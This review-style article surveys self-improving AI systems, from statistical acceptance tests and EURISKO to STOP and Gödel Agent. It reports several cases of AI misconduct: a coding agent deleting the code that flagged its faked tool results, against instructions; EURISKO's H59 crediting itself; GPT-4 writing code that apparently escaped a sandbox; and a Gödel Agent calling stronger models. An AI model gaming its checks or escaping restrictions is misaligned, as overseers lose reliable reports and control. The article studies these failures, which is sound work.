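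Proving things about the network is also difficult, even though all its weights are known. A network that classifies black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible inputs, far too many to check one by one. Verification tools can sometimes cover a whole region of inputs at once and prove, for instance, that no slight change in brightness will alter the label of a particular photograph. They can't prove that the network recognises every cat, because nobody has a formal definition of which images show cats. For a proposed training run, the machine has no new weights to reason about until it has done the training.

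Because of rounding, a faster training routine may not be equivalent to the one it replaces, even if it only adds the same numbers in a different order. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, a computer evaluates (1 + 10^16) − 10^16 as 0, but 1 + (10^16 − 10^16) as 1. Reordering the sums in training can likewise change the network's weights slightly. Proving the difference harmless would require a theorem about how the trained network behaves, and developers usually measure the effect instead.

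Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose using statistical evidence instead of proofs of improvement for self-modification in general. They consider such proofs difficult to obtain for learning systems judged by noisy observations. Statistical evidence gives a weaker guarantee than proof.

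## Accepting a change by test instead of proof

Most systems that change themselves keep a change if it raises their score on a set of tasks. Such a test needs no axioms about the world and usually takes far less effort than a proof. But the score is only an estimate of the utility. A change can raise the score by luck, or because the tasks reward something other than what the designers wanted. Statistical methods can reduce the errors caused by luck, though they also cause some improvements to be missed, and they can't correct a test that rewards the wrong thing.

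### How luck looks like improvement

Suppose 80 versions of a coding agent are equally good, and each would solve 40 percent of all the tasks it could ever face. A researcher scores each version on its own random sample of 60 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true rate, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.063, or about 6 points.

The best of 80 independent scores is typically about 2.4 standard errors above the average, so the winner will score about 55 percent, 15 points above its true success rate. If all the versions attempt the same 60 tasks, their errors are no longer independent, because an easy sample raises every score. The winner's lead over the others will then be smaller, but still due entirely to luck.

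A held-out test removes this bias. On 60 new tasks, the winner will score 40 percent on average, so the 15-point gain disappears. A single score on 60 tasks can still be off by about 6 points, and reducing that to 2 would take 600 tasks.

Harmful changes can also pass the test by luck. The simplest acceptance rule, called *greedy*, keeps any version that scores higher than the current one. Suppose a change lowers the true success rate from 40 to 37 percent, and the old and new versions each attempt a separate set of 60 tasks. The worse version will score higher about a third of the time, and the system will then build its next change on it.

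*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports a case in which a greedy rule accepted a change that lowered performance on held-out problems. The change told a programming agent to consider, before finishing, whether its program would pass the first example in the problem. This seems sensible, and the average score on a sample of 40 problems rose from 60.5 to 64.5 percent.

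The evidence for this change was very weak. The agent did better on 4 of the 40 problems, worse on 2 and the same on 34. If gains and losses were equally likely, there would be a 34 percent chance of at least 4 gains among the 6 problems where the result changed.

*SAGE* (2026) traces such lucky acceptances to the "optimizer's curse" and compares versions task by task rather than by their total scores. This removes the noise from tasks that both versions solve or both fail. For two agents that each solve about 60 percent of tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 11 points if they attempt separate sets of 40 tasks, and about 6 points if they attempt the same 40 and get different results on only 6.

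*PACE* (2026) treats each comparison as a bet on the new version. The test starts with a stake of 1 and ignores ties. With the settings that Gao and colleagues used, it multiplies the stake by 1.5 whenever the new version wins and by 0.5 whenever it loses. If the new version is no better than the old one, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The rule accepts a change when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. With four wins and two losses, the stake would be only

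1.5⁴ × 0.5² ≈ 1.27.

The limit of 1 in 20 holds whenever the test stops, so the test can end early if the evidence is clear and continue if it is not. But the limit applies to each change separately. If a system tests 30 useless changes and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 79 percent.

### A fixed budget for mistakes

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits the chance of a mistake over the whole life of the system. Its designers choose a total error budget δ, such as 5 percent. The machine then separates the search for a change from the test that confirms it:

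1. The improver proposes changes by any method and picks a promising one on development data.
2. Before drawing any confirmation data, the machine fixes the candidate, the test and an error level αₖ, where k is the number of the confirmation test.
3. It compares the candidate with the present version on newly drawn tasks.
4. It accepts the candidate only if the evidence passes a test that a useless change would pass with probability at most αₖ.
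5. It deducts αₖ from the budget, whatever the result.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. This gives

P(the machine ever accepts a change that does not help) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The bound allows the result of one test to influence which change the improver proposes next, as long as each test is valid given everything that came before it. One suitable schedule is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), which adds up to exactly δ over infinitely many tests. Another is a harmonic schedule, which makes αₖ proportional to 1/k and needs a limit on the number of tests. With a budget of 5 percent, they give these levels:

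| Confirmation test | δ/(k(k + 1)) | Harmonic schedule for 30 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 0.63% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 0.13% |
| 30th | 0.0054% | 0.042% |

Candidates that fail on the development data never reach a confirmation test, so they cost nothing.

The falling levels make later improvements harder to accept. Suppose a new version truly wins 55 percent of its comparisons with the old one, and a test may use at most 512 comparisons. Wu and colleagues calculate that their test would accept this version 29 percent of the time at a level of 5 percent, but only 4.6 percent at the level of the tenth test in the first schedule. No other test with the same limits could accept it more than 14.6 percent of the time.

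More data would help. By a standard approximation, the test needs about 600 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of accepting this version at the 5 percent level, and about 1,700 at the tenth test's level. But if the number of comparisons never grows, a system using such tests will accept only finitely many changes, even if it never runs out of improvements to propose. The theorem does not give a useful estimate of when the system will stop accepting changes.

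### What the budget achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tried the Statistical Gödel Machine on a small numerical problem, choosing how finely to divide an interval when approximating an integral. They could calculate every setting's true success rate, so they knew which changes helped. A rule that used only the development data accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5 percent of 2,000 simulated runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none and reached a final success rate of 77.7 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for the other rule, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

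This is good evidence for a separate confirmation test but not for a shared budget, because a rule that confirmed each change at a fixed level, without a budget, also made no mistakes and used slightly less computation. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, even the rule without confirmation made no mistakes.

A second simulation shows the budget's drawback more clearly. Over 40 rounds, the improver proposed a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful changes. With separate tests, 3 to 4 percent of runs accepted at least one change that did not help, compared with at most 0.2 percent with the budget. But nearly all the mistakes that the budget prevented were changes with no effect. When the larger improvements on offer were fairly small, the budgeted system accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, about three-quarters fewer than the 1.3 accepted with separate tests.

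The machine also trained an image classifier on 100 categories of photographs. In the first round it proposed lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. In 25,000 comparisons, the new classifier alone was right 3,941 times and the old one alone 954 times, so the machine accepted the change. On another set of images, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 77.4 percent.

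In the second round, another reduction looked 0.43 points better on the development data. It had 401 wins and 405 losses in the confirmation test, so the machine rejected it. The run shows the whole procedure working, but it had only two rounds and used a simple, fixed improver. The machine tuned a classifier's training and did not get better at finding changes.

The guarantee holds only if the confirmation tasks represent the tasks that matter and the utility function and scoring stay the same. It is also much narrower than the Gödel machine's guarantee, because a target theorem compares a change with everything the old program could later become. This test compares only how well the two versions perform now, so a change that raises the current score could pass even if it makes every later improvement harder to find.

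### Limiting the proportion of mistakes

A system can recover from a bad change by making better ones later, so designers may not need to rule out every mistake. Gao and colleagues instead limit the *false evolution rate*, which is

the average of (accepted changes that lower the true score by ε or more) / (all accepted changes).

The ratio counts as zero if the system accepts nothing. The designers choose a limit q for this rate and divide it among the rounds, so that round t receives a share cₜ. If the system has accepted R changes so far, the error level for the next test is

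αₜ = cₜ × (R + 1).

The factor R + 1 allows a higher chance of error on each test as more changes are accepted. If the rule accepts a bad change, the total number of accepted changes will be at least R + 1, so this mistake adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final proportion of accepted changes that are bad. The chance of the mistake is at most αₜ, so it adds at most cₜ on average. The cₜ add up to no more than q, so the expected proportion of bad changes is also at most q.

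In the experiments, q was 0.30 and there were 30 rounds, so an equal share was 0.01. With equal shares, the error level starts at 1 percent and rises to 5 percent after four accepted changes. A language model adjusts the shares to give promising changes an easier test. If it adjusts them badly, the system misses improvements, but the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee is weak. With ε set at 10 points, it allows up to 30 percent of accepted changes, on average, to lower the true score by 10 points or more. A change that lowers the score by 9 points does not count as a mistake, and the definition does not prevent several such losses from adding up.

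It also depends on an assumption about reused tasks. Each round draws 40 tasks from the same pool of 200, so after ten rounds the system has used about 89 percent of the pool. The improver learns from earlier results, so its later proposals may do better on these tasks than on new ones. Gao and colleagues assume that reuse makes an unacceptable change look at most 2 points better than a change exactly at the 10-point limit. They concede that they cannot determine the right correction from data.

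A further theorem shows that the rule will accept nearly every improvement as the tests grow larger, provided that each test uses a share of the pool that shrinks toward zero and the improver almost always proposes at least one improvement. The experiments were far from meeting the first condition, because each test used 40 of the 200 tasks in the pool.

Gao and colleagues compared acceptance rules for agents that edit their own scaffolds, using two language models and three benchmarks of reading comprehension and programming. They ran each combination five times and measured the results on 300 held-out tasks. The table averages over the six combinations:

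| Acceptance rule | Gain in score | Accepted changes that did not help | Improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| *PACE* | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding test) | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| Gao and colleagues | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The new rule made few mistakes and had the highest average gain. The greedy rule's average gain was about a point lower, and it did better than the new rule in two of the six combinations, although nearly half the changes it accepted did not help. The starting scaffolds contained deliberate weaknesses, so a few good repairs could produce most of the gain. The greedy rule had a clearer disadvantage in its largest fall from an earlier level, which averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 for the new rule.

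The Statistical Gödel Machine did badly mainly because it tested changes on so few tasks. Its Hoeffding test assumes almost nothing about how the scores vary, so with 40 tasks a change must score about 32 points better to pass in the first round and about 47 points better by the tenth, even with the generous 50 percent error budget that Gao and colleagues gave it. A version that used a Bernstein test instead never accepted a change. These results don't rule out that an error budget could work with more data or a sharper test, such as the one Wu and colleagues used on photographs.

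### How flexible a learner may become

A system that keeps changing itself can also become so flexible that a good score on past data is no evidence that it will do well on new data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) identifies exactly when a worst-case guarantee of learning still holds after such changes.

In the main example, a learner sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its fit. Suppose it has 20 different numbers whose labels came from coin tosses. A polynomial of degree 19 can match all 20 labels, but it would not help predict the label of a 21st number, even though each increase in degree looked like an improvement on the available evidence.

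The *VC dimension* measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree at most d, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues consider the *reachable family*, which contains every model the system could come to use under its own rule for changing itself. They prove that

the reachable family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is at most some finite number K.

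A family of models is "learnable" here if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to come close to the best model in the family, whatever process generates the data. If the VC dimension is finite, scores on a large enough sample are close to the true scores for all the models at once. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples m there is a set of 2m inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A learner given m examples sees at most half of those inputs, and the labels of the rest could be anything.

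The limit must apply to the whole reachable family, not to each stage separately. A stage that contains a single model has a VC dimension of 0, but a system that can move through infinitely many such stages may be able to reach every possible labelling.

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a *Two-Gate* rule. The system may accept a change only if

- its error on validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, and
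- the new models belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here ε is a limit on how far any measured error in the family can be from the true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The old error might be ε lower than it looked and the new one ε higher, so a measured improvement of 2ε + τ guarantees a real one of at least τ. With n validation examples and a failure probability δ,

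ε is proportional to √((K + log(1/δ)) / n).

This limit covers every model in the family at once, so the system can reuse the same validation data for any number of changes without using up an error budget. The designers must choose the family and the thresholds without looking at those data. The theorem also assumes that the examples come independently from one unchanging source, an assumption that fails if the system's own actions affect what it sees next.

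The required improvement can be very large. Suppose K is 10, n is 10,000, δ is 5 percent and the constant of proportionality is 1. Then ε is about 0.036, and a change must reduce the measured error by more than 7 percentage points. If K is 1,000, the reduction must exceed 63 points. For a neural network with billions of weights, ε would be far above 1, and no change could pass.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such networks often learn well in practice. Their theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data, and real data are usually much easier to learn from than the worst case. Any real computer has finite memory and can hold only finitely many models, so the VC dimension of those models is always finite. The practical question is whether K is small compared with the amount of data.

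The system must also leave the Two-Gate rule alone, because relaxing the limit on flexibility would often raise its immediate score. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring any change to the rule to preserve the same limit. They don't claim to have solved the resulting regress, in which each safeguard needs another to protect it.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

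All these methods assume that the score measures what the designers want. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold and tests the results on benchmarks, shows what can happen when the score doesn't. The agent's language model sometimes hallucinated tool use, writing out a command and a report that all tests had passed when it had run nothing.

The researchers had the system try to fix this fault. The scaffold added special markers to its records whenever a tool really ran, and the scoring program checked the model's own text for these markers, which would show that the model had imitated a tool's output. One version of the agent reduced the hallucinations and scored well, though not perfectly. Another got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent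 results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

A stricter statistical test would not have caught this, because the second version would have scored just as well on fresh tasks. A larger sample would only have increased confidence in the false conclusion. The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agent, and they saw more cheating of this kind when they left it visible. But the score also depended on the code that wrote the records, and the agent could edit that code. Putting it out of the agent's reach would have blocked this trick, but not every way to raise the score without fixing the fault.

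### From formal proof to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, rank the signals that can guide self-improvement from most to least reliable:

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers, type systems | Applies to few tasks |
| Execution | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | A wrong program can pass |
| Learned judge | Reward models, language models that grade answers | Only as good as the judge, and open to exploitation |
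| Self-assessment | A model's confidence, or agreement among its own answers | Easiest to exploit |

Chen and colleagues find that systems with signals higher in this ranking have shown stronger self-improvement. For example, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to discover algorithms, rely on programs that score every candidate automatically. The researchers describe the pattern as qualitative and "not a measured law".

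In one study, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent, and the models increasingly just reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round was enough for them to make progress again. Another study explains how self-assessment can make a model worse. If training rewards the model's confident answers, it most strongly reinforces the mistakes the model is most sure about.

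Language models that grade answers agree with people about 80 percent of the time, but they tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. Optimising answers against a learned judge can improve their true quality at first and then lower it, while the judge's score keeps rising.

The ranking may partly reflect what researchers can demonstrate. Improvement at proving theorems is easy to show because a proof checker can confirm it, whereas an equally large improvement at writing essays might go unrecognised. A reliable signal can also leave out part of the goal, as when a proof checker accepts a theorem weaker than the one intended.

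Many research decisions still have no reliable signal to guide them. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which twelve leading models judged the soundness of 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already assessed. The models consistently overrated the proposals' soundness, so a system that relied on them to choose its next experiments would accept too many bad ideas. Even accurate judgments of soundness would not identify which questions are worth asking.

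## Self-modifying programs before language models

Programs that revised their own methods were running decades before language models. The most famous is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat began developing in 1976 and later ran at Stanford University. It wrote new rules for itself, including rules for writing rules, and kept the ones that seemed to work.

### How EURISKO revised its rules

EURISKO grew out of an earlier program by Lenat called AM, which started from 115 concepts in set theory and looked for new ones by modifying and combining short pieces of code. It found natural numbers, multiplication and primes. After its first 200 discoveries, it began producing useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent.

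Lenat blamed AM's *heuristics*, the rules of thumb it used to choose what to try next. He had written them for sets, and AM could not revise them when it moved on to arithmetic. He therefore stored EURISKO's heuristics in the same form as all its other concepts, so that one heuristic could modify another.

In Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), each concept is a *unit*, a record with named slots. A heuristic's slots include a quick test of whether it might apply, a slower test of whether it does, and the actions it takes. Each unit also has a score called Worth, between 0 and 1,000, which rises or falls with experience. When several heuristics apply, the program generally prefers those with higher Worth.

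One episode shows how EURISKO changed the heuristics it used to improve itself. It had a heuristic for generalising anything that had often succeeded, and it applied this to another heuristic, H12, by replacing "and" with "or" in H12's quick test for relevance. The new version passed the test much more often but never turned out to be relevant. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which said never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic, did well enough in later use to become permanent, and EURISKO followed it in later rewrites of its heuristics.

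EURISKO could also invent new kinds of slot and edit some of its own code. For instance, it found that a fast equality test in the programming language Lisp could sometimes replace a slower one, and made the substitution in its own functions. Most of these edits introduced bugs, though a few were improvements. Lenat had made the main control loop editable too, but changes to it "always resulted in bugs".

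In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Only 11 were valuable new heuristics, and 7 were useful new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO did much better at a war game called Traveller. In the game's national tournament, each player had a trillion credits to build a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly 10 values each, which allowed some 10^50 designs. Lenat entered the rules by hand as 146 new concepts and supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships.

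EURISKO then changed the fleet, simulated a battle against the previous version and looked for rules that explained the result. It made random changes at first, but later followed heuristics such as "more armour is better". The most general was to choose nearly extreme values. After about 10,000 battles, the program had settled on 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, this fleet lost about 50 ships while destroying all 20 of its opponent's.

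EURISKO won in 1981, although Lenat had never played the game. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet. Johnson reports that they then asked Lenat not to return.

Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat conceded that such discoveries had little to do with real naval design, but his goal was to win the tournament.

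The victories are better evidence that EURISKO could search for designs than that it improved itself. Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60 percent of the first win and the program with 40 percent. He reported no comparison with a version whose heuristics stayed fixed.

The second win more strongly suggests self-improvement. The organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, which Lenat told Johnson would have been too little time in the first year. Most of the general heuristics from 1981 still applied, and the "nearly extreme" rule quickly led to a ship with almost no defences, which played a key role in the new fleet. The program had apparently become faster at designing Traveller fleets, though Lenat had also gained a year's experience.

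### The heuristic that took the credit

H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, soon had a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat could not see why. After watching it closely, he found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The scoring system then rewarded H59 for the discovery, though it had done no useful work.

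This is an early case of a score rising without any real improvement. Lenat had trouble preventing it because the heuristics could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally stopped them from editing a small part of the code, and EURISKO worked better as a result.

Another heuristic written by EURISKO was to delete all machine-written heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This rule also applied to itself, and it happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

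### Explanations for the stall

Lenat's first explanation was that AM had succeeded largely because mathematical functions happen to be short in Lisp, so a random change to one often produces another meaningful function. Heuristics written as Lisp programs could run to more than a page, and the same kinds of change almost always ruined them.

Dividing heuristics among many slots reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful changes became common again. But each new subject required new kinds of slots. Lenat found that EURISKO needed about one new kind for every seven heuristics it discovered. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) likewise gives representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories.

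After partly reimplementing both programs, Haase (1987) argued in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program stops when it cannot use its new concepts to form further ones. AM, for example, had a procedure that turned lists of equal length into a standard form, which Lenat recognised as numbers. The procedure worked only on a few built-in kinds of list change, and the standard forms had no such structure left. It could not process its own output, so AM used it only once.

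In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) gave a different explanation. He argued that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, often by analogy, and that EURISKO knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. His remedy was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to enter common knowledge by hand until the system could learn mostly by itself. He expected it to reach that point around 1994, but Cyc grew to tens of millions of entries without doing so. This counts against his explanation, although hand-written facts may have been the wrong kind of knowledge.

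These accounts are compatible, but nobody tested them properly at the time. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because no follow-up studies examined the causes of its successes and failures. Outsiders could not study EURISKO for decades because Lenat never released its code. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes finding the code in a Stanford archive in late 2023, after Lenat's death had lifted the password protection. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, provides a version that runs on a revived Lisp system, so researchers could now stop the program from revising its heuristics and measure the difference.

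### Evolving the programs that evolve programs

In his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Schmidhuber proposed applying genetic programming to itself. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, makes new ones by altering and recombining them, and selects those that do best at a task. The procedures for altering and recombining programs are normally fixed, but Schmidhuber pointed out that they are programs too, so the same method could evolve them.

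In a hypothetical example, one such procedure swaps random lines between two programs, and 2 of every 100 offspring are better than their parents. Another swaps whole subroutines, and 9 of every 100 offspring are better. The second procedure scores higher, so it is used to produce more offspring. Programs at a third level alter and recombine the procedures, and a fourth level can do the same to the third.

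The difficulty is that each level takes many more runs to evaluate than the one below it. If evaluating a program takes one run, evaluating a procedure that makes programs might take 100, and evaluating a procedure that makes such procedures might take 10,000. Lenat had met the same problem in EURISKO, where testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might first have to use the heuristic to create a dozen concepts and then test them.

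### The success-story algorithm

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues, including Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering, replaced this tower of levels with a single program that could change any part of its own behaviour. The program chooses each instruction according to a set of probabilities, called its *policy*. Some instructions move an agent or read its surroundings, while others change the probabilities, including those of making further changes.

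The *success-story algorithm* decides which of these changes survive:

1. Before a series of changes, save the time, the total reward so far and the old probabilities on a stack.
2. Carry on acting until the next checkpoint.
3. Calculate the average reward per step over the whole life of the system, and since each surviving change.
4. If these averages rise from the oldest to the newest, keep everything. Otherwise undo the newest change and repeat this step.

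Let R(t) be the total reward by step t, and let v₁ to vₖ be the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. The condition in step 4 is

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < … < (R(t) − R(vₖ))/(t − vₖ).

Suppose a system earns 10 units in its first 100 steps and then makes change A. It makes change B at step 200 and change C at step 300:

| Step | Total reward | Average over whole life | Average since A | Average since newest change | Result |
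|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.200 (A) | Keep A |
| 300 | 45 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.150 (B) | Undo B, keep A |
| 400 | 75 | 0.188 | 0.217 | 0.300 (C) | Keep A and C |
| 600 | 95 | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.167 (C) | Undo C, keep A |

C looked excellent at step 400, but the algorithm keeps testing each change, and by step 600 the average since C had fallen below the average since A. Unlike the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which stores every successful program permanently, this algorithm can drop a change that has stopped helping.

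The average reward since A also includes the rewards that followed every later change. If A brings little reward by itself but makes the system better at finding further changes, the rewards from those changes help keep A in place. The average also counts time spent learning, so a change that leads to long and fruitless self-modification lowers its own average.

The method cannot determine why the reward changed. In the example, C might have been a good change followed by bad luck or a harder environment. The algorithm also has to undo changes in reverse order, so removing a bad old change means losing the good ones made after it.

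In one experiment, two simulated agents moved through an area of 600 by 480 pixels with obstacles, keys and doors, and could sense only a small part of it. They received a reward for reaching a goal, which they initially did about once every 300,000 steps. After 130,000 trials, or about a billion steps, trials were 60 times shorter on average across four runs. This shows that a system can learn a hard task by modifying itself, but it doesn't separate the benefit of a better policy from the benefit of a better way of changing the policy.

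The rule also makes changes harder to accept as the system succeeds. Once the agents earn reward as fast as the task allows, a new change can at best match the average reward rate since the previous change. The rule requires a higher average, so the system keeps no further changes.

### Networks that change their own weights

A neural network's weights normally stay fixed after training. In 1993, Schmidhuber proposed a network that could keep changing its weights while it ran. It would have extra inputs for reading its weights, and extra outputs for selecting a weight and specifying a change to it. Since the weights determine these outputs, the network could also change the way it changes itself. Addressing weights one at a time was cumbersome, and few if any practical studies followed for almost three decades.

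Kazuki Irie, Schmidhuber and colleagues revived the idea in 2022 with a *self-referential weight matrix* that can change many weights at once. For each input x, the matrix W produces four things: an ordinary output y, a key k, a query q and a number b. Leaving out some normalisation of x, k and q, the calculation is

(y, k, q, b) = W·x

new W = W + s(b)·(W·q − W·k)·kᵀ

The function s turns b into a learning rate between 0 and 1. The update moves the matrix's response to the key toward its response to the query. For example, if the key has length 1, the learning rate is 0.25, and one component of the response is 2 for the key and 6 for the query, the update raises that component for the key to 2 + 0.25 × (6 − 2) = 3. The update applies to the whole matrix, including the rows that will produce the next key, query and learning rate.

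Irie and colleagues tested the matrix on few-shot learning, in which a network sees a few labelled images from unfamiliar classes and must then classify new images from those classes. They also trained it to play several video games with levels generated by a program. It performed about as well as established methods in both settings. This kind of self-modification is therefore practical, but it did not produce a network that kept getting better at learning. The network learned how to modify itself through ordinary gradient descent, which set its initial weights by repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that reduces errors. The network could not change this training procedure.

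### Optimisers that train themselves

An *optimiser* is the rule that turns information about a network's errors into changes to its weights. People designed the usual optimisers, such as Adam, but a small neural network can also act as one after training on many example tasks. That training itself requires an optimiser, and researchers normally used Adam. In 2020, Luke Metz and colleagues showed that a neural-network optimiser they had trained could train a new copy of itself from scratch.

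In 2021, Metz and colleagues removed the hand-designed optimiser. They started with a population of learned optimisers with random weights and used them to update the population's own weights. At intervals, the system compared their results and replaced weaker members with copies of stronger ones. Progress was slow at first because the random optimisers updated weights poorly. As they improved, they trained themselves better, and progress sped up.

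This system is one of the clearest early examples of recursive self-improvement, because the component that improves also does the improving. But people still chose the form of the network, the training tasks and the rule for replacing weak members. An optimiser with a fixed number of weights has a performance limit on a fixed set of tasks, so the acceleration has to end. Further improvement would have required a new architecture or new tasks, which the system could not generate.

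### Where the useful changes ran out

Every system that ran searched a small space of changes to its own improver, even when the problems it worked on were enormous. EURISKO edited entries of a few lines, the success-story learners adjusted the probabilities of a fixed set of instructions, and the neural systems adjusted a fixed number of weights. In spaces this small, trial and error could find useful changes often enough to continue. When those ran out, the improver could not generate other kinds of changes. By Yampolskiy's stricter standard, no working example of recursive self-improvement was known in 2015.

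A larger space would not have helped by itself. When EURISKO designed computer chips, about one candidate in 500 was interesting, and Lenat thought a rate of one in a billion would have made the task infeasible. Random edits to large programs were much less productive than edits to slots, because a program's thousands of parts depend on one another, so almost any change breaks something. To improve ordinary code, an improver would need some idea of what the code was for.

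## Coding agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Language models are trained on huge amounts of code and on the comments, bug reports and explanations people wrote about it. As a result, the changes they propose to a program usually make some sense, unlike most random edits. Ren and colleagues credit foundation models with drastically reducing the space a self-improving system has to search. From 2023 onward, researchers used this ability to build systems in which a language model edits the program that calls it.

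### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer starts from a short program called the seed improver. Given a program and a way to score it, the seed improver asks the language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. To turn this process on the improver itself, Zelikman and colleagues needed a way to score improvers. They defined the *meta-utility* of an improver I as the average score of the solutions it produces on a set D of n tasks:

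û(I) = (1/n) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), over all tasks (u, s) in D

In round t, the current improver then works on its own source code, with û as the goal:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

The first I(t−1) on the right is the program that runs, and the second is the text it edits.

The main task was *learning parity with noise*. A hidden rule selects some of the digits in a ten-digit binary string and labels the string by whether the sum of those digits is odd or even. Some of the labels are wrong, and a program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. Routine algebra would solve the problem if all the labels were right. Zelikman and colleagues chose this task partly because solutions to better-known problems are easier to find online.

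With GPT-4, the average score on held-out problems started at about 61 percent and rose over the first three rounds. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average fell. Only 12 percent of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3 percent. In one kind of failure, GPT-3.5 wrote an improver that replaced bits of text at random. This did little harm to the short programs that solved the parity task, but it damaged the improver's own longer code. The loop has no protection against this, because the damaged improver also makes the next edit.

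GPT-4's improvers often used standard search methods. One kept the three best solutions found so far and alternated between refining them and asking for more unusual ideas. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver that had done well after four rounds and applied it, unchanged, to five new tasks:

| Task | Initial solution | With the seed improver | With the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT (making a logical formula true) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
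| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| String Grid Distance (a puzzle about strings) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (placing facilities) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The prompts for self-improvement never described the parity task, so GPT-4 couldn't tailor the improver to it directly. The table is good evidence that the system found a better general method of improving programs, although the gain on the last task was tiny.

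Some of the changes broke the rules of the experiment. The seed improver ran new code in a restricted environment, but in 42 of 10,000 attempts to improve the seed, GPT-4 wrote code that appeared to escape the restriction. In the accompanying comments, it gave reasons such as efficiency. Adding a comment to the seed that told the model not to change the restriction setting didn't reduce the rate. In another case, an improved program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent.

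### From optimiser to agent

The Self-Taught Optimizer improves short programs and returns them. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, gave a language model access to the running code of a whole agent. The agent can inspect its own functions in memory and replace them without restarting. If π is its method of solving tasks, I its method of improving itself, r its latest score and g its goal, one step is

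(π(t+1), I(t+1)) = I(t)(π(t), I(t), r(t), g).

A single step can therefore change the learner, the improver or both. Despite its name, the Gödel Agent doesn't prove anything about its changes.

The agent scored 64.2 percent on multilingual school mathematics problems when GPT-3.5 answered the test questions. A simple prompt to reason step by step scored 28.0 percent, and an earlier system with a fixed improver scored 53.4 percent. On three other benchmarks, the agent's lead over the earlier system was at most 1.5 points. A version without restrictions scored 90.6 percent on the mathematics problems, mainly because it called stronger models such as GPT-4o.

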